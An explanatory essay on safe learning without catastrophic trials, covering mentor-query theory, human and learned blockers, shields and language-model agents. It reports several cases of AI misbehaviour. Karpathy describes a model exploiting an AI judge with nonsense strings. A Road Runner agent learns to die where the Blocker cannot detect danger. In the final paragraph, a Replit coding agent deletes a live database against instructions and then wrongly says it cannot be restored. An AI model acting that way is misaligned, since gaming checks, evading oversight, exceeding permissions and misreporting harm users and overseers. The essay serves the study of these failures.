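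Waymo tests its robotaxis extensively in simulation, yet in 2026 it issued recalls over how they handled flooded roads and construction zones. Simulated driving hadn't removed every serious problem before the cars encountered it on the road. The fault may not have been in a world model, since errors in sensing, maps, planning rules or testing could produce the same behaviour. Engineers can then turn a single real failure into thousands of simulated practice runs, with different depths of water or arrangements of cones.

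## What must be supplied from outside when a disaster may never be tried?

When a simulator leaves out a danger, the car may first encounter it on a real road. A crash there can be a *catastrophe*, an outcome that the car can't repair or make up for by driving well afterwards. To avoid even the first catastrophe, a learner needs information that its own trial and error can't provide.

### Two worlds that look the same

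Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows why with two imaginary worlds. In one, a learner earns 1 point per step as long as it chooses action *a*. If it ever chooses *b*, it falls into a *trap*, where it earns nothing forever, whatever it does. The other world is the same, but with *a* and *b* swapped. A car would face this problem at a fork where one of two bridges has collapsed and it can't see which.

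Before its first choice, the learner has no evidence about which world it is in, so it must choose *a* with the same probability p in both. Over T steps, its expected loss compared with the best policy is about

The value is (1 − p) × T in the world where *b* is the trap and p × T in the world where *a* is the trap.

The two losses add up to T, so in at least one world the learner expects to lose half or more of the possible points. Tossing a coin makes the two losses equal, but then the learner has a 50% chance of falling into the trap in either world. Waiting, if that were also an option, would avoid the trap but earn no points. Better planning can't help, because the only evidence comes from an action that may be fatal.

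*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result about learners that are guaranteed to become optimal in the long run. Unless the world offers near-perfect rewards forever, such a learner eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible for it to reach.

### Why ordinary guarantees don't help

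Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy would. A typical guarantee is that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

These guarantees rely on assumptions that make traps harmless. Some assume that the learner can always get back to where it was, and others that someone resets it after each episode. Still others compare the learner only with what the best policy could do from the learner's current position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that a trapped learner counts as successful under this comparison, because no action would do better from there.

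An average can also be low when disaster is nearly certain. Suppose a car makes T drives, each with the same chance of a catastrophe. The table compares a car whose chance per drive is 1/√T with a more careful one whose chance is 1/(T√T).

| Drives (T) | Chance per drive, 1/√T | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance per drive, 1/(T√T) | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
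| 100 | 10% | 99.997% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 0.0000001% | 0.1% |

Both cars' average risk approaches zero as T grows, so both meet the ordinary standard. But only the careful car's *total* risk approaches zero. To achieve this, a learner has to know roughly how long it will be driving and take more care when the period is longer.

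### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built this stricter standard into a mathematical model. At each step, the learner sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, action) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between two products:

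regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (learner's chance)

The learner never sees these payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was. The learner learns only from the mentor. The aim is for regret to approach zero while the learner asks about a shrinking share of situations. Low regret is worth little if the mentor is reckless, and Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding any application that has no safe mentor.

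Advice about one situation also has to be useful in similar ones. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, the model assumes that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some fixed number L. Suppose L is 0.001 per metre and the mentor has shown the car what to do 20 m from a wall. Doing the same at 22 m can then lower the car's chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 0.002. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.

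Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, the learner can fail. By the negative theorem, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. This means that in some worlds the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The learner asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, so it can only guess in those. If half its guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Local generalization keeps the average risk from each mistake down to 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

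The positive theorem avoids this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the family contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The family "brake if the wall is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, since no policy in it brakes for a far wall but not for a near one. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations arise with some randomness, the learner's regret and the share of steps at which it asks the mentor both approach zero. The theorem also holds when an opponent chooses the situations freely, but then the family must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter requirement.

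The learner in the proof asks the mentor for help at random moments to find out which policy in the family the mentor is following. This limits how many mistakes the learner makes. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the learner is considering. This limits how bad each mistake can be.

### When the learner also has a job to do

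A car that never moves may avoid every crash, but it is useless. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds ordinary rewards. It also allows actions to have permanent effects, with no resets, and compares the learner's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the learner falls into a trap on its first step and the mentor doesn't, the learner keeps losing points for the rest of the run.

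The proof splits the regret into the part from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would and the part from acting worse than the mentor would in the situations the learner reaches. Local generalization, which now also applies to what happens after each action, keeps both small. The total is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe alone. Since that regret approaches zero, the average loss of reward per step does too.

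The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring the formula's other factors, a learner with n = 1 would ask about 32,000 times in a million steps. With n = 10, it would ask about 530,000 times in a million steps, and it would still ask at about 28% of steps over a trillion steps. A camera picture contains thousands of numbers, so this guarantee is far from practical unless the learner has a much shorter description to work with.

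Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also note that someone who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food, a source of caution that their model leaves out.

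### Putting the knowledge into a prior

A Bayesian learner rates possible worlds much as EMPA rates possible rules, starting from a *prior*, a list of worlds with a probability for each. A prior that gives the two worlds equal probability can't solve the problem by itself, but Kosoy shows how an adviser can. The adviser never enters a trap, so the learner needs to ask only once. If the adviser chooses *a*, then *b* must be the trap.

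Kosoy's general algorithm delegates a choice to its adviser whenever some still-plausible world implies that the adviser would never take the action the learner wants. If the learner looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The adviser only needs to avoid traps every time and have at least a small chance of taking the best action, and the learner can then outperform it. But the proof covers only a finite number of possible worlds, situations and actions, and the true world must be one of the worlds considered.

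*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that considers an infinite list of possible worlds, including ones that never repeat a situation. The learner takes the most probable worlds until they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst result across those worlds is best. It asks a mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

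This makes the learner avoid events that have never happened, even if nobody has told it that they are dangerous. For example, imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until the car enters deep water, after which every reward is zero. The two worlds predict the same things until then, so no amount of safe driving on dry roads can lower the twin's plausibility relative to the true world. As long as the twin is among the worlds the learner considers, entering deep water has a worst-case value of zero, and the learner will do something else or ask.

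The probability that the learner ever causes a particular new event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the true world's prior probability, and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be 99.99999% to lower this limit to 1%. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise w considerably. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking approaches zero. But they don't say how long this takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of worlds.

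Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make a learner cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the learner has little to gain from something new and a lot to lose. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.9, and a new plan has a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of earning −1,000. The new plan is worth

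0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

so the learner keeps to the familiar one. If even its best plan is worth −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor. It also lets a mentor take over at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, when choosing its own actions, the learner won't cause an unprecedented event that a short computer program could recognise. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they also prove how quickly the learner catches up with the best of several mentors. The mentors need only know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

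The exact method cannot be computed, so any real system must approximate it. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows when an approximation still hands over control at the right times. The true value of the best plan has to differ from the threshold by more than (L + 1) × b, plus any error in planning, where b is the upper limit on error in the learned predictions. With L = 1,000 and b = 0.001, that margin is about 1 point. A larger L makes the learner more cautious but requires more accurate predictions.

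### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to reach. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can't ask for help but can always *abstain*, which earns 0. Otherwise it follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It is told that this policy works in one familiar situation and that rewards change at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

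They prove that any learner that always acts on its first step, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, caution also fails, because the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile. Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region where it finds evidence of harm. Its average regret approaches zero if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

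The learner still gets a lot from outside: a policy that works somewhere, knowledge of where it works, and a safe way to do nothing. Doing nothing is safe for a parked car but not for one moving along a motorway.

### A penalty for a crash that didn't happen

Practical systems for preventing catastrophes are older than most of these theorems. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner crossing a grid that contains lava. If the learner tries to step into the lava, a human keeps it where it is and sends it a reward of −200 or less. The learner gets no sign that anyone intervened.

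A policy-gradient method can learn from this penalty just as it would from a real fall. The penalty conveys the human's knowledge of lava to the learning rule without the disaster taking place. But the learner still has to *attempt* the dangerous action, so someone has to be watching when it does.

The overseer's judgement doesn't have to be exact. Suppose their estimate of each action's long-run value is never off by more than 5 points, and they block every action that seems more than 10 points worse than the best. Abel and colleagues prove that the overseer will then never block the best action, and that the learner can never take an action more than 20 points worse than the best.

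They tested blocking on a policy-gradient learner in *Catcher*, a simplified version of Pong, with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. A program did the blocking instead of a person. After 400,000 actions, an unblocked learner had nearly caught up with the blocked one, but its total score over all of training was about five times worse.

Speed also makes blocking harder. Abel and colleagues note that an overseer can stop a slow car at the last second but has to recognise the danger much earlier with a fast one.

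### Four and a half hours of watching

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put real people in this role in *Trial without Error* and compared them to the licensed driver who sits beside a learner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a program play an Atari game and blocked its catastrophic moves. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

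The researchers chose one kind of catastrophe for each of three games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the programs still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, it reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

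*Road Runner* was harder partly because the program could gain points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the program learned to wait for the Coyote to kill it in the top right corner, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, the death rate was 20 times lower.

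Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong, the program never stopped causing them, because it kept forgetting what it had learned, much as Lipton and colleagues' network did. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

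The cost in human time is

time per decision × decisions per catastrophic attempt × catastrophic attempts needed

For Pong, this took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts), but only because the untrained program attempted catastrophes so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 decisions, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For falls from ledges in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year. They suggested that the person could take breaks while the program was in familiar situations, which is close to the rule that Plaut and colleagues later analysed.

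### Never making the same mistake twice

A *shield* is a filter that prevents a learner from taking certain actions in certain situations. Most early shields enforced a safety rule that someone had written beforehand. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) instead built one from the learner's own disasters. They compare the learner to a toddler who touches a hot stove once and never does it again. Their method, ShieldPPO, adds a table to PPO. The table records each catastrophic action and the situation it was taken in, and the learner can never take that action in that situation again.

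A test of ShieldPPO used a grid where reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. Most of the other safety methods learned poor policies, and some hardly moved. Only ShieldPPO always found the best route. It also never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated one within 200 episodes. Ten learners sharing one table found the best route about ten times faster than when each had its own, because each could avoid mistakes the others had already made.

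But each mistake still has to happen once. The grid had about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, and the researchers designed it so that a mistake in one place gave the learner no information about others. A table like this would also help little on a road, because a car never meets exactly the same situation twice. A neural network could generalise from the recorded mistakes, but it might then block safe actions or let an old mistake happen again.

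ShieldPPO also needs someone or something to identify the action that caused each disaster. In the earlier hidden-wall example, the driver's mistake was entering the bend at 20 m/s. A table that recorded only her last action before the impact would forbid braking.

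## What changes when the learner starts from a language model?

ShieldPPO's table is empty until a learner makes its first fatal mistake. A language model starts with some information about other people's mistakes, because its training text includes accident reports, safety manuals, physics textbooks and news stories.

Training works through this text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its parameters then shift to make the token that actually comes next more likely. Suppose a news story reads "The car hit the wall at 60 km/h and the driver broke both legs". A model can predict the end of that sentence well only if its parameters connect fast crashes with injuries. It gets no reward for this and has never driven a car. The change to each parameter is

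learning rate × [slope of the log-probability of the next token in the text]

This is the REINFORCE rule with the reward fixed at 1, except that a human writer chose the action. If the model gives "legs" a probability of 0.1%, a policy-gradient learner with a reward of 1 for that word would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce it by chance and learn from it. In text training, the word is already in the text, so the model learns from it the first time.

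A language model can learn about car crashes from text only because people have crashed and someone has written about it. It may learn too little about a danger nobody has described, or learn the wrong thing if most descriptions come from films in which cars burst through walls undamaged.

### Reasoning with fixed parameters

A trained model can use this knowledge without any further change to its parameters. Suppose a language model controls the car from the earlier example and is told that the car is travelling at 20 m/s and that a wall will come into view 30 m ahead. Before choosing, the model writes out the same calculation as the driver and concludes that the car needs 49 m to stop, so it has to slow down now. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so when it chooses, its input includes a written prediction of a crash as well as the description of the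 situation. This can make the model far less likely to keep the car's speed than it was before it wrote the calculation.

New observations can work in the same way. If the car skids at one bend, a description of the skid is added to the input, and the model can allow for a slippery road at the next bend. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model loses what it learned when the input is cleared, unless someone has stored the information or trained the model on it.

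There is good evidence that written reasoning affects what a model does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through a grid of walls to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it pick a direction immediately. On average, the model gave the direction it eventually took a probability of 35% during the first tenth of its reasoning and 92% during the last quarter. They then gave it the map from one decision and its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different direction. It gave the direction from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the one it had originally chosen for that map only 13% to 17%. Evidently, reasoning can help a model avoid a wall, or lead it into one if the reasoning is bad.

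### Unfamiliar games with the names removed

Many books give braking distances, so a model might handle the car example by recalling something very similar. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also work out rules that nobody has told them. They used recordings of 32 people who learned simple video games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games with nine levels each. The study counts twelve games, six for each of two groups of players, but the groups had five games in common, so there were seven different games.

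In *Bait*, for example, the player has to collect a key and reach a door without stepping into a hole, which is fatal. Pushing a box into a hole makes the hole safe to cross. People saw only coloured squares with abstract symbols, so nothing looked like a key or a hole. Eight language models received equivalent information as text: each object's colour and position, the score, what the player was carrying and how the last attempt had ended. Five were Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, and three were DeepSeek models. All eight reasoned in writing before each move and could reread their earlier reasoning, but their parameters never changed. Their instructions included general hints about grid games and how to discover rules, but not the rules themselves.

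Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player took to win a level for the first time, which they call discovery time. They compared each program's discovery times with people's by measuring the average shift, on a logarithmic scale, needed to turn one set of times into the other. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.28 means the times typically differ by a factor of about 1.3, and a distance of 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

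| Player | Distance from people's discovery times | Median steps per repeat win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| Eight language models | 0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) to 0.65 (DeepSeek V4-Flash) | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| Double DQN (DDQN) | 3.07 | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |

EfficientZero learns a world model that predicts what its actions will do, and it searches through the predictions before it moves. Botos and colleagues tried 256 configurations of it for each game and gave it three easy practice levels, which count towards its distance of 3.22. It still needed far more experience than people, much like the model-free DDQN. Its repeat wins were short, which suggests that it could plan well once it had learned a level. It needed so much experience because its world model started with no knowledge of games, so it had to learn what a hole does by reaching one. EMPA started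 with built-in concepts, and the language models started with what they had learned from text.

Matching people's discovery times is different from winning as often as they do. People solved 75% of the levels, compared with 64% for EMPA and 28% for DDQN. The language models ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 65% for DeepSeek V3.2. A first win can be timed only on levels that a player wins, so the measured distances from people's times leave out failures. The smallest Qwen model's times were closer to people's than EMPA's were, even though it solved only 12 of 108 levels. People also had 60 seconds per level, while the programs had a limited number of steps.

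The models were less efficient than people at winning a level again. They often repeated their first winning route exactly, even when a shorter one appeared in their reasoning. One model went to the door, then to the key and back to the door, instead of collecting the key first. Some smaller models also failed to react when a moving character was in a different place from before, which could be dangerous if the character were deadly. This habit was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

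The study has two gaps as evidence on the problem of the wall. It counts steps rather than deaths, so it doesn't show how often a model avoided a fatal object before touching it. The models' exact training data is also unknown, and may well have included descriptions of similar games.

Botos and colleagues also used the models' internal activity to predict activity in the players' brains. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best language models and below 0.015 for the best reinforcement-learning program. But they recorded the models' activity before any reasoning began, so the result is about how the models represent a scene and doesn't show that they plan as people do.

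Newer models are much better at learning unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, another collection of such games, leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

### Learning from a sentence instead of a score

Language models also train by trial and error, usually with one score per answer, even though a model may spend a minute writing that answer. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that this was like "sucking supervision through a straw". He also saw a problem with using a second model to judge the work in more detail, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge. In one case he described, answers began sensibly, then turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh", but still got perfect scores.

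Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. The score carries far less when one outcome is rare, as with rare crashes. An error message can give much more information, such as the line where a program divided by zero and the input that caused it.

However, such feedback is often available only during training. A model can read a criticism and write a better second answer, but users want the first answer to be good. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both answers improved the second but hardly changed the first. One of their solutions trains the model to give the improved answer without first reading the criticism.

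This solution needs the right baseline, such as the average score of the first answers. Suppose a quarter of the first answers and all of the second answers are correct. Each second answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the model can learn from its corrections. If the baseline were the average score of the second answers instead, each would have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

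Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced in January, doesn't need a second answer. It uses one model as both student and teacher:

1. The student answers a question without any feedback.
2. A program tests the answer and returns its results, such as an error message.
3. The teacher, which is the same model, receives the question and the feedback. If another attempt at the question has succeeded, it receives that too.
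4. The teacher goes through the student's original answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token, now that it has the feedback.
5. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The advantage of each possible token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In one example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave the token that sets the end of the list a probability of 80%, and the teacher gives it 20%. The token's advantage is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. Where the teacher and student agree, the advantage is 0 and nothing changes. GRPO would instead give every token in the failed answer the same advantage. Similarly, a car given specific feedback could learn that it braked too late but steered well, rather than only that the drive was bad.

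Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on competitive programming problems. It reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO still beat GRPO when they averaged its advantages into one number per answer, so part of the gain came from the feedback itself.

SDPO can also learn before the first success, whereas GRPO gets no reward signal when every answer fails. On very hard problems, where the original model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find one. The model still has to fail before it gets any feedback, but a program that fails a test in a sandbox does no harm.

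When the teacher was always an exact copy of the latest student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training became unstable and eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher that never changed, and 49.3% or 50.6%, depending on the method, with one that changed slowly. SDPO also relies on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with model size.

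Feedback on failures is less useful when the teacher has no successful attempt to compare them with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found that SDPO did much worse when the model made only one attempt at each question. In their method, the model writes an explanation of each failure and keeps a list of general lessons, removing any that turn out to mislead it. The teacher then reads the explanations and the lessons. On a set of programming puzzles that the model almost never solved at first, this method reached 35.8% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for a version of SDPO. The written reflection is similar to how Karpathy said people review what went well and badly after working on a problem.

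### Do models look ahead when they can?

A language model may contain a lot of information about the consequences of actions and still not use it before acting. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested nine models that could consult a simulator before each move. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was an exact copy of the task, so its predictions were correct. The table shows results for six of the models.

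| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the simulator. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, which is encouraging because that task is closest to avoiding a wall. Other models often simulated the same actions repeatedly, misread the results or kept changing their plans. When Qian and colleagues made the models use the simulator before acting, average success fell on all four tasks. But as they describe the procedure, each simulated move used up one of the agent's limited turns, so some of the loss may have come from having fewer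 real moves left.

The same models used a simulator even less when they answered questions about pictures. GPT-5 never used it, and several others used it in fewer than 1% of cases. The simulator for these questions was a video generator that sometimes produced confusing images, so ignoring it may have been sensible. Qian and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, and the strongest model they tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

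Models can also look ahead without a separate simulator, by predicting the result of an action in their own reasoning. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict what a computer would return, given the history of a session and the next command. The team then tested the model, without further training, as an agent that carries out tasks itself. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.25% to 39.55%, and its scores on six other tests also improved.

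The team checked the predictions in the model's reasoning against what happened. The share that were correct rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after. If errors were independent, the chance of getting five predictions in a row right would rise from 17% to 29%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting a message. The trained model predicted that changing the routing settings wouldn't help, because the server checks recipients before routing, so it changed the list of recipients instead. The untrained model got the order of these checks wrong and ran out of time.

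These figures cover only the turns in which the model made an explicit prediction, so they don't show how often it looked ahead. The agent's score and the accuracy of its predictions rose together, which makes it plausible that better predictions helped. But the training may have improved other skills too, such as handling long inputs.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also describes using a language model as a simulator for training other agents. If an engineer thinks to request a rare failure, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation, an agent that has never experienced it can practice handling it in simulation. The request can be written in ordinary language. Agents trained in simulations that were instructed to include faults and incomplete results improved from 21.5% to 33.8% on MCPMark, a test of using software tools. Without those instructions, agents reached only 24.6%.

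### When a model knows better

A correct prediction doesn't help if the model ignores it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a row of buttons that gave different average rewards. They asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to choose between the buttons using a standard method that adds a bonus to each button's average reward. The bonus is larger for buttons the model has tried less often. The model had to write out the method, calculate the values and then press a button.

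The model's reasoning identified the correct button 87% of the time. But when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, the best-looking button among those it had already tried. (The introduction to *LLMs are Greedy Agents* gives 64%.) This is worrying because the model often didn't act on its own correct reasoning, though keeping to familiar buttons isn't reckless and may be safer than trying everything.

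Schmied and colleagues studied only Gemma 2 models, which are small and old by late-2026 standards, and didn't test the leading models of their own time. They also found ways to reduce the problem. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more, and the 27-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as the standard method when it had to try every button once at the start.

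Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap in October 2026 with gpt-oss-20b in its grid of walls. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the value the model loses by not choosing the best action, given those beliefs. Suppose a model is 90% sure there is a wall ahead. Going forward is worth 1 if the way is clear and 0 if it isn't, so it is worth 0.1 on average. Turning is worth 0.8. A model that goes forward therefore has a gap of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

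Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its actions became more consistent with its estimated beliefs, although those beliefs became harder to read from its internal activity. These numbers are rough because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's actions after reasoning.

In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model moved straight into a wall. When they asked it separately about the same positions, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, and the model may not have used that information when it chose its move. Hitting a wall in this grid also only wastes a move. But changes in the model's preferred move during its reasoning point to the same problem. The preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one 161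 times, and in 66 of those cases the model still answered all six questions about its current situation correctly.

Larger systems in real use can also act against what they have just read. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. It also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't good evidence of what caused it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones. That separation protects live data even if an agent ignores its instructions during development.
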